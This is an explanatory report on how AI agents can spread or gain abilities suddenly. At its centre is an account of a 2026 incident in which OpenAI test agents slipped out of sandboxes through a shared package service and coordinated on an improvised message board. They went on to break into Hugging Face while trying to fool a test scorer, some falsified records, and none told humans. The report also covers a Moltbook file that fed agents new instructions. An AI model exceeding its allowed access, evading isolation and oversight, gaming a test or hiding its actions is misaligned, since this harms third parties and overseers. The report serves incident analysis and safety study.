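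The last piece has such a large effect because the success rates of the stages in a process multiply. If there are four independent stages, and an agent succeeds at three of them 90% of the time but at the fourth only 1% of the time, it completes the process in 0.7% of attempts. Raising its success rate at the fourth stage to 90% brings the total to 66%. The same improvement would barely help an agent that was still bad at the other three.

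A deployed AI system can gain an ability it lacks from the work of people who have never heard of it. In an example from Critch and Krueger, two groups don't coordinate. Group A has deployed a system that lacks one key cognitive ability, and the system becomes prepotent, and so unstoppable, when it acquires that ability from an algorithm that Group B has published.

Both groups could have tested their own work carefully, but Group A would have tested a system without the ability, and Group B an algorithm without the system. Critch and Krueger add that some members of each group might foresee what the combination could lead to and carry on because their own incentives favour finishing the product. They compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because doing so benefits each of them locally. They call the build-up of individually harmless parts "AI pollution".

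The example assumes a system that can find a published algorithm and use it without help. That was a big assumption in 2020, but it is more plausible now that agents can install and run software on unfamiliar machines. However, adding a new tool is still much easier than acquiring a new cognitive ability.

Critch and Krueger count the moment when a deployed system becomes prepotent as a deployment event, because people lose control then just as they would if a prepotent system were newly released. A safety review done only at launch would miss such an event. Developers could also miss it while the system is running, because they know too little about how the system now interacts with the world, overlook the information they have, or study that information carefully and still fail to predict what will happen.

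One proposed remedy is to assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. A list of 1,000 published tools contains 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. It seems more practical to start with widely deployed systems, identify what each one lacks, and watch for anyone about to publish the missing piece.

### Mass release in early 2026

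OpenClaw took advantage of a much milder overhang by connecting capable models to full mailboxes, both of which already existed. It is a free, open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. It runs on a user's own computer and connects a language model, usually from an outside company, to the user's messages, email and calendar, so that the model can carry out tasks while the user does something else.

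Little happened for two months. Then, in the last week of January 2026, the number of copies of OpenClaw that anyone could reach from the public internet rose from around 1,000 to over 21,000, according to an internet scan reported in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. The number doubled roughly every day and a half. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports a separate scan that found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. By late March, the reported figure was about 500,000, according to *ASTELD* (2026), and more than 15,000 of those copies had known flaws that would let an outsider run commands on the machine.

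These counts used different methods, so they don't form a growth curve. They also measure exposure rather than total use. Steinberger's software accepts only local connections by default, so a cautious user's copy wouldn't appear in a scan. Censys also found that most of the exposed copies still prompted visitors for an access token. But the exposure was something of a surprise, because a personal assistant designed for a trusted home computer had ended up on the open internet in large numbers within weeks. *ASTELD* attributes this to configuration mistakes, people running the program on rented cloud machines, and users who chose to open it to outside connections.

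Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in the same week as the surge. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) gives a similar figure for 2 February. The number was widely repeated, but it is a poor guide to how many agents were really there. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months. It found that about 185,000 agents, or 12% of the registered total, had ever posted or commented. It also cites an investigation in which the security company Wiz traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

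The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day. De Marzo and colleagues describe the early growth as a "launch transient", and extrapolating from the first week would have been misleading. Embedding also depends on agents staying after they arrive, and most of these did not persist on the site.

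The way agents connected to Moltbook is more worrying than their number. OpenClaw has a scheduler that regularly wakes the agent to work through a list of recurring tasks. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joining Moltbook added an instruction to fetch a file from the site's server every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* puts the interval at about four hours. With either interval, whoever controlled the file could have given new instructions to most of the connected agents within half a day. The owners had approved the connection only when they installed it, and might not have noticed a later change to the file.

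### Muse and Dots

Later in 2026, large companies released personal agents on a much bigger scale. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". It can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. About a quarter of them used it on any given day.

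The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives a stricter measure of use than the number of people who set up an agent. Internal data showed that a few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. That is still many agents with access to real accounts. More than a quarter of Muse users shopped with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average.

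Meta planned the launch but did not foresee its size. In the first week the company had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits because volumes were "above what any of us expected", as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, quotes Zuckerberg. He also told investors that it was difficult to forecast how fast the network would grow, while saying that Meta expected Muse to serve billions of people eventually. The limit for now is computing cost, which he expected to fall more than tenfold per user within a year. (Strictly, he spoke of cost efficiency improving by more than ten times.)

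OpenAI released its own agents, called Dots, more gradually. In September, it offered them to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. It tested them with selected subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in November, then released them to that plan worldwide on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Asked about the initial restriction, chief executive Sam Altman said that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

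This looks like a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks the results before each one. The steps gave OpenAI about two months of experience with a smaller group. But the company said it could take the December step because efficiency had improved. Unlike a required safety check, cost can hold a system back for months and then stop doing so after one engineering improvement, whether or not anyone has finished studying the earlier users.

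Default settings can also bring agents into use suddenly. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* notes that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. These organisations get the agent without doing anything, and their staff may start using it before their security teams have considered it. Updates to software that is already installed can spread even faster. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

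There is evidence that hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly. They have to consider procurement rules and liability, whereas a person can quickly install a consumer agent such as Muse. Such agents could therefore become widespread before these institutions have decided on a policy for them, and the institutions would still have to handle the emails, bookings and refund requests the agents send.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

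Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI abilities themselves appear suddenly. The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that such abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from smaller models (quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

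Some of the evidence from Wei and colleagues came from few-shot prompting, in which the user shows a model a few worked examples before asking a question. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that they counted an ability as emergent if models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better than chance beyond it. Scale here means the amount of computation, number of parameters and size of the training data. If abilities really behaved this way, a developer could test every model up to the threshold and learn nothing about what models just past it could do.

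Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) summarises their finding: a jump on one metric can be a smooth rise on another. A shorter version of the 50-step calculation shows how. Suppose a model is adding numbers and each answer has five digits. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently, it scores 8% on a test that accepts only perfect answers. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. A test that gives credit for each digit would show a steady rise from 60% to 95%.

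The reply answers the claim that these jumps are mysterious, but it is less reassuring about sudden embedding than it might seem, because success in the world is often all-or-nothing, as it is on the strict test. For example, a copy that gets 49 of 50 installation steps right does not run. The finding is still useful in practice because people can measure the quantity that rises smoothly and work out when the all-or-nothing result will follow.

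Much of the later work attempts this. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that measures success finely enough to detect small gains in small models, then extends the trend to larger ones. This would help the developer in the earlier example, who saw no successes in 100 runs. At a true success rate of 0.5%, 10,000 runs would produce about 50 successes. Another method uses proxy tasks, simpler tests on which early scores correlate with later performance on the harder ability. The survey cites evidence that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but "not entirely unpredictable".

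Forecasters can also focus on the wrong measure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* observes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting the performance of the best models than to predicting average performance. The best models matter more in this scenario because one capable agent may be enough to start a population or find a method that others can copy.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports the most precise predictions so far of when a model will acquire an ability, though only in small models. The timing can differ between training runs of the same model because each run begins from different random values. Howe forecast it for individual runs by watching for a change inside the network that comes before the ability. Howe fixed the forecasting rule, then tested it on two setups not used to design it. The ability appeared within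 the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs in a different language, with no false alarms.

The precursor also came before the ability in three families of publicly available models. In one, OLMo-2, it had already formed at an early checkpoint where the ability was still absent. But researchers could not use the public models to test whether the method predicts differences between runs, because all versions of another family, Pythia, acquired the ability at the same point in training. The larger limitation is that researchers must choose the ability beforehand and know its precursor. No precursor is known for an AI's ability to keep copies of itself running on strangers' machines, which probably combines many skills.

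### Which routes people could have forecast

The reliability route is the easiest to forecast. Someone who knows the success rate per step, the length of the task and the number of agents can estimate roughly when the first success will come, and correct the estimate if the agents tend to fail together. The remaining risk is that the trend changes, as it did when AISI had to shorten its estimated doubling time. A forecast based on the older figure would have given too late a date, but it would still have described the right kind of event.

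In principle, researchers should be able to forecast when R will cross 1, because the copying rate and the survival time can both change smoothly. Laboratory tests now give some idea of the copying rate. They cannot measure survival time on real networks, because it depends on how quickly thousands of unconnected owners notice something wrong. Until researchers have a better estimate of survival time, they can say that improved models are raising R, but not how close it is to 1.

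Overhang is different because its timing depends on somebody else's decision. Group A could test its system every day and find the same gap each time until Group B publishes something that closes it. Testing each stage separately would at least reveal the gap. AISI's RepliBench did this for self-copying. Its results gave developers reason to worry about models getting better at staying on a machine, but didn't show when that improvement would arrive or who would make it.

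No capability measurement would have predicted mass release. OpenClaw had been available for two months before its use surged, and the models behind it didn't suddenly improve in the last week of January. Meta knew when it would launch Muse, but outsiders could not have worked out the date from a benchmark, and even Meta misjudged the demand. A company that can't predict demand can still limit the number of users in advance, as OpenAI did when it restricted Dots to Pro subscribers. Nobody could have limited the number of OpenClaw users, because anyone could download it.

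## What happened when AI agents reached the internet unplanned in 2026

People deliberately put AI agents on the internet by releasing or installing OpenClaw, Muse and Dots. In 2026, agents also reached the internet from tests meant to keep them offline, or did things online that nobody had approved. The largest of these incidents began inside OpenAI in the spring and led in July to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of it, as did outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

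### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and no approved way for one agent to contact another. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service, which kept copies of software packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. Many sandboxes shared this service, so an agent could leave files there for others to find. By exploiting flaws in the service, an agent could also make it contact outside websites.

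The events began with tasks that agents could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it could not open, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service, failed, and left a stray file behind. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing database file left a note on the service asking any other agent with the file to upload it. This was the first message between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The next day, other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

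By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, partly with the help of information on the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The activity continued through June.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards off to see a model's full ability. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

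The agents carried on until their traffic knocked out the package service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence of a break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route to administrator rights. A fresh copy of the service was running by 6 July. (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the rebuild to 8 July, but METR also gives 6 July.) The rebuild incidentally erased the message board, although the leaders handling the incident did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered.

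OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), less than two days after the new service came online. By that afternoon they were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks then began looking for help on other companies' services. On 10 July, one found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted some secrets from a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon they could run commands on the company's machines. Over the weekend they spread into several clusters, or groups of connected servers, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday 13 July.

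On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an entire attack on the company. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Over the next five hours, while staff investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of a machine in a research cluster. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of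 the attack, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In that disclosure, Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### How long it took OpenAI to notice

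OpenAI's detection lag depends on which event one counts from.

| Event | Date | Days until the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| First known file that agents left on the package service | 20 April | 90 |
| First message between isolated agents | 12 May | 68 |
| Internet access, which an internal team saw at about that time | 26 May | 54 |
| Alert after which the test continued | 27 June | 22 |
| Outage of the package service | 4 July | 15 |
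| Tests resumed | 7 July | 12 |
| First compromise of Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 |

Strictly, each figure should be a day longer, because OpenAI did not understand what the alert meant until 20 July.

The 68-day figure is a little unfair, because the note asking for a missing file did no damage and someone who read it on 12 May was unlikely to have predicted a break-in at another company. The 54 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's own staff had seen agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to.

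OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face shut them out about two days after the first compromise. It had the advantage of watching its own servers, and it used a language model to find related security signals. The attack ended six days before OpenAI's alert, so OpenAI's monitoring played no part in stopping it.

Luck may have helped Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, since they had not been discussing a shared deadline. The attack was therefore much weaker by the time Hugging Face cut off access.

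The agents had also become faster. After the first note in May, two weeks passed before an agent successfully used the package service to reach the internet. In July, agents were online about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR examined. One possible reason, based on OpenAI's account, is that the internal research model behind most of the activity had been trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. Because OpenAI left the problem alone in May, it had less time to react later, and it may also have produced a model that was better at causing the problem.

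### What METR and Redwood found

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' records. They published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents on 7 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but with reduced safeguards.

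The main board grew quickly. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The agents switched to attacking Hugging Face even faster. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and within hours more than 90% were.

This growth did not require copying. OpenAI had started the agents, and the population on the board grew as they found each other. Tracking the reproduction number would have given no warning, because agents that are already running can organise as fast as they can read and write.

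The board also gave the agents a memory that outlasted any single run. When the agent that founded the main board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Some agents ran experiments whose results would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. By 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, a few were signing their messages cryptographically.

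The agents coordinated imperfectly. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of its investigation. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR took no payment but did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

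The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, because there were about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught them making mistakes and interpreting the records too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had lied. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the original agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

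The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable despite these problems. METR tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its records produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many of the records have gaps, so they contain only slightly more than 90% of what agents did there. METR's account of the agents' reasons depends much more on the AI agents' reading. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the warning signs, so the account of what staff saw in May and June comes only from OpenAI.

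### An attack to pass a test

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR gives a slightly different and stranger explanation.

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible because the flaw in the program does not allow the attack that the task demands. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent proves that its attack worked by retrieving a secret piece of data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a method for generating the secret for any task without carrying out the attack.

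The agents could have submitted the result and passed. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the secret. So they looked for ways to fool that check, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so breaking into another company did nothing for their scores.

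METR used an AI agent to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifier labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. It labeled 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and this was the main motive for about 30. The two motives overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test. METR found no sign that they planned to escape or to harm Hugging Face.

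But the agents went beyond their instructions, which allowed only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside the task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent held back at first because Hugging Face was not part of its assignment. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, treating the message as if it were permission from somebody in charge.

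Only three to six of the roughly 1,300 records show an agent considering telling a human what was happening, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to report and did not look for one.

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model. It found that as training went on, agents probed their surroundings for openings more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents increased.

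### Other incidents, and how long they took to surface

According to The Decoder, METR has a list of 44 incidents in which big developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results. Several of the 2026 cases took much longer to come to light than the attack on Hugging Face.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI may have known earlier. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable.

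AISI was quicker, disclosing in August the unsanctioned actions that agents had taken during its July tests. Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs. Such a review can find incidents that set off no alarm, but only after they are over.

The harm in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases was small. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the portal breach minor, and the false tip ended up marked as spam. That may be partly why the cases took so long to surface, since one more bad tip on a police website gives nobody a reason to investigate. In OpenAI's case, the agents' traffic crashed a service that people needed, and staff opened a security incident the next day. If incidents that cause little disruption are the hardest to find, the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample that overrepresents agents that broke something.

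### Careless containment or a warning shot

Some security specialists saw the Hugging Face incident as a familiar kind of failure, although the attacker was unfamiliar. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Hamiel (2026) urged colleagues to put the incident in perspective in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs untrusted code and limiting what machine accounts can do. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, "not the moves it makes". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. On this reading, OpenAI gave very persistent systems an impossible job in an environment they could escape,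 and they kept working on the job.

OpenAI had connected its sandboxes to a service that could reach the internet, and many of the sandboxes shared credentials. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that agents taking ExploitGym can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, which is strong evidence that the setup mattered.

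Careless containment explains only how the agents got out. Neither it nor obedience explains why they went through the gap when their instructions ruled it out, why hundreds joined an attack that many of them had recognised as out of bounds, or why some gave up their own chances on the test to help others.

On 22 July, the day after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) called the incident a warning shot. OpenAI adopted the phrase in August and paused some of its training. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, also sees the 2026 incidents as warning shots. OpenAI treats the incident as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed the models' alignment, meaning what they were inclined to do, as much as the security around them.

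This reading accounts for the evidence from training, where the behaviour grew because it earned rewards. It also fits the evidence that agents from more than one developer have misbehaved under different kinds of containment. However, several organisations may simply have been careless in similar ways.

Calling the incident a warning shot is also partly a claim about the future, and there is less evidence for that part. METR did not test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The attack was aimed at passing a test, so it does not show what an agent with a more dangerous aim would do. OpenAI also has an interest in using the phrase, because a warning "for us and for the world" sounds better than an alert that its staff did not act on. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* raised the opposite concern, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what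 the incident implied.

The two readings are compatible, but they differ on how much better sandboxes would help. If containment was the whole problem, better sandboxes should end it. If training produces agents that look for a way out whenever they get stuck, better sandboxes will reduce escapes but not attempts, and the remaining gaps will matter more as models improve. The evidence favours the second reading, because the agent on 8 May tried to get online and failed, and others kept trying over the following weeks until they succeeded.

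Even the hundredfold improvement is less comforting at this scale. As a crude illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would leave seven, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face tokens and post them where all the others could use them.

### The signs that people had already seen

A warning shot reveals a danger while there is still time to correct it. By that standard, OpenAI had at least two before July. Staff saw the internet access in late May, about 46 days before the first compromise of Hugging Face, and the alert of 27 June came 14 days before it. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the incident on 26 August. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have". Axios summed up the technical report by saying that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on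 several warning signs.

The information was spread across different groups. An internal team knew in late May about the message board and the internet access. The responders on 27 June knew that ExploitGym agents were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network. A week later, the leaders in charge of the outage response either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. They saw a crashed service and an intruder with administrator rights, so they treated it as a conventional security problem, and by those standards they did well. They closed the hole, revoked the credentials and had a new service running within about a day of taking the old one down. But the agents were still inclined to look for holes, and they had found another by 8 July.

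Context helps explain the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so staff could easily mistake an alert about suspicious network activity for a sign that the test was working. Staff at an AI company also see models cheat on tasks all the time, usually in harmless ways such as looking up an answer. The few warning signs that matter are easier to recognize in hindsight. Still, letting the test run risked much more harm than stopping it. A pause of a few days would have delayed some research, while continuing gave the agents another week with administrator rights over a service that many sandboxes shared.

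Weekend timing may have made things worse. The 27 June alert, the 4 July outage, the first compromise of Hugging Face and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It now also expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The pause rule may matter more than alerting staff sooner, because on 27 June an alert reached the on-call staff, who correctly identified which agents were responsible and how they were communicating, but let the test continue.

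## Why fast spread outruns the human response

OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The harm from a delay like that depends on how fast the problem grows. An agent that sends a hundred unwanted emails a day will have sent 800 after eight days, which is bad but manageable. If an agent copies itself and the copies do the same, one agent can become hundreds in the same eight days.

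### A model of growth and delay

Suppose a population starts with N₀ copies and doubles every T days. After t days its size is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the number of copies doubles every T days, a delay of D days multiplies it by 2^(D/T). An eight-day delay leaves 256 times as many copies to deal with if the doubling time is one day, but only 2.2 times as many if it is a week.

Responders can also remove only a limited number of copies per day, c. A population of N copies that doubles every T days gains N × ln 2 / T copies per day, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so responders can shrink it only while N is below c × T / ln 2. When the population grows faster, this limit is lower and the copies reach it sooner. If responders can remove 1,000 copies a day and the doubling time is one day, the limit is about 1,440 copies, and a single copy grows into that many in 10.5 days. If the doubling time is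 12 hours, the limit falls to about 720 copies, and the population reaches it in under five days.

| Doubling time | Growth during an eight-day delay | Largest population that 1,000 removals a day can shrink | Time for one copy to grow that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 65,536-fold | 720 | 4.7 days |
| 1 day | 256-fold | 1,440 | 10.5 days |
| 3 days | 6.3-fold | 4,330 | 36 days |
| 1 week | 2.2-fold | 10,100 | 93 days |

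The outcome is very different on either side of the limit. With a one-day doubling time, a team that starts with 1,400 copies to remove will finish in about five days, while a team that starts with 1,500 will face about 60,000 ten days later. But after the first day the two populations would be about 1,360 and 1,560, and a team with only a rough count might not know whether the population was shrinking or growing.

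Extra staff help less than one might expect, because doubling the team's capacity gives it only one more doubling time before it is too late, and a tenfold increase gives it only 3.3. Starting a few days earlier has the same effect and costs much less.

If removals rise in proportion to the number of copies, as they would if every machine had security software that looked for them, whether the population shrinks no longer depends on its size. A population that would double every day without removals shrinks if the average copy survives less than about 35 hours, which is equivalent to R being below 1.

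The model leaves out at least three important things. Copies run out of suitable machines, so growth slows and the formula greatly overstates the later stages. Defenders can get better tools. After studying one copy, they may be able to write a program that finds the rest, which could raise c from 1,000 a day to a million. Agents can also adapt by changing how they get into machines or where they keep their files. Even if they don't, defenders will tend to find the most conspicuous copies first, so c may fall when only a few hundred are left.

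### Slammer and Code Red

Computer worms provide the best measurements of growth like this. Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes.

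The real worm was somewhat slower. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled much of the available bandwidth. The formula has no such limit, so it would give 2^423 copies after an hour, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

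Slammer spread so fast because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet and didn't have to wait for a reply before sending the next copy. It contained nothing designed to do damage, but its traffic cut many sites off from the internet. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and so did data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington.

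People responded well by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the network but did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. Blocking was also unusually easy, since little else of importance used the same network port. If Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. Moore and colleagues point out that a better-designed worm could have stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant. People would then probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

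Code Red was much slower, with a doubling time of 37 minutes, and people had more warning. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited on 26 June 2001. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly, because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. Two analysts at the security company eEye received records of its attacks the next day and worked through the night to analyze it.

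On 19 July a new version appeared in which each copy tried different addresses, and this small change was enough to make it spread quickly. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. Attacks were so frequent that day that some machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch.

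The outbreak stopped because the worm's author had programmed it to quit spreading at midnight UTC and attack the White House website instead, not because people contained it. Over the following week, owners patched their machines at about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return on 1 August. Of 359,000 machines, 1.5% is about 5,400, which Code Red at its peak had infected in less than three minutes. By a rough estimate from the model, a team that could clean 5,400 machines a day would keep up with a 37-minute doubling time only while fewer than about 200 machines were infected. Code Red would have passed that point within five hours of the first infection.

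The worm did return on 1 August, and it infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The share of patched machines rose substantially only then, from 32% to 64%. Recovering from Code Red and the worms that followed it is estimated to have cost over $2.6 billion.

Many owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. Infections rose around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many of the machines were office computers whose users didn't realize they were running a web server. Microsoft, which had released the patch, owned the networks with the most infected machines.

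### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a good example of limited capacity to respond, although nothing in it copied itself. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would therefore sell faster when trading increased, even if the extra trades came from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth.

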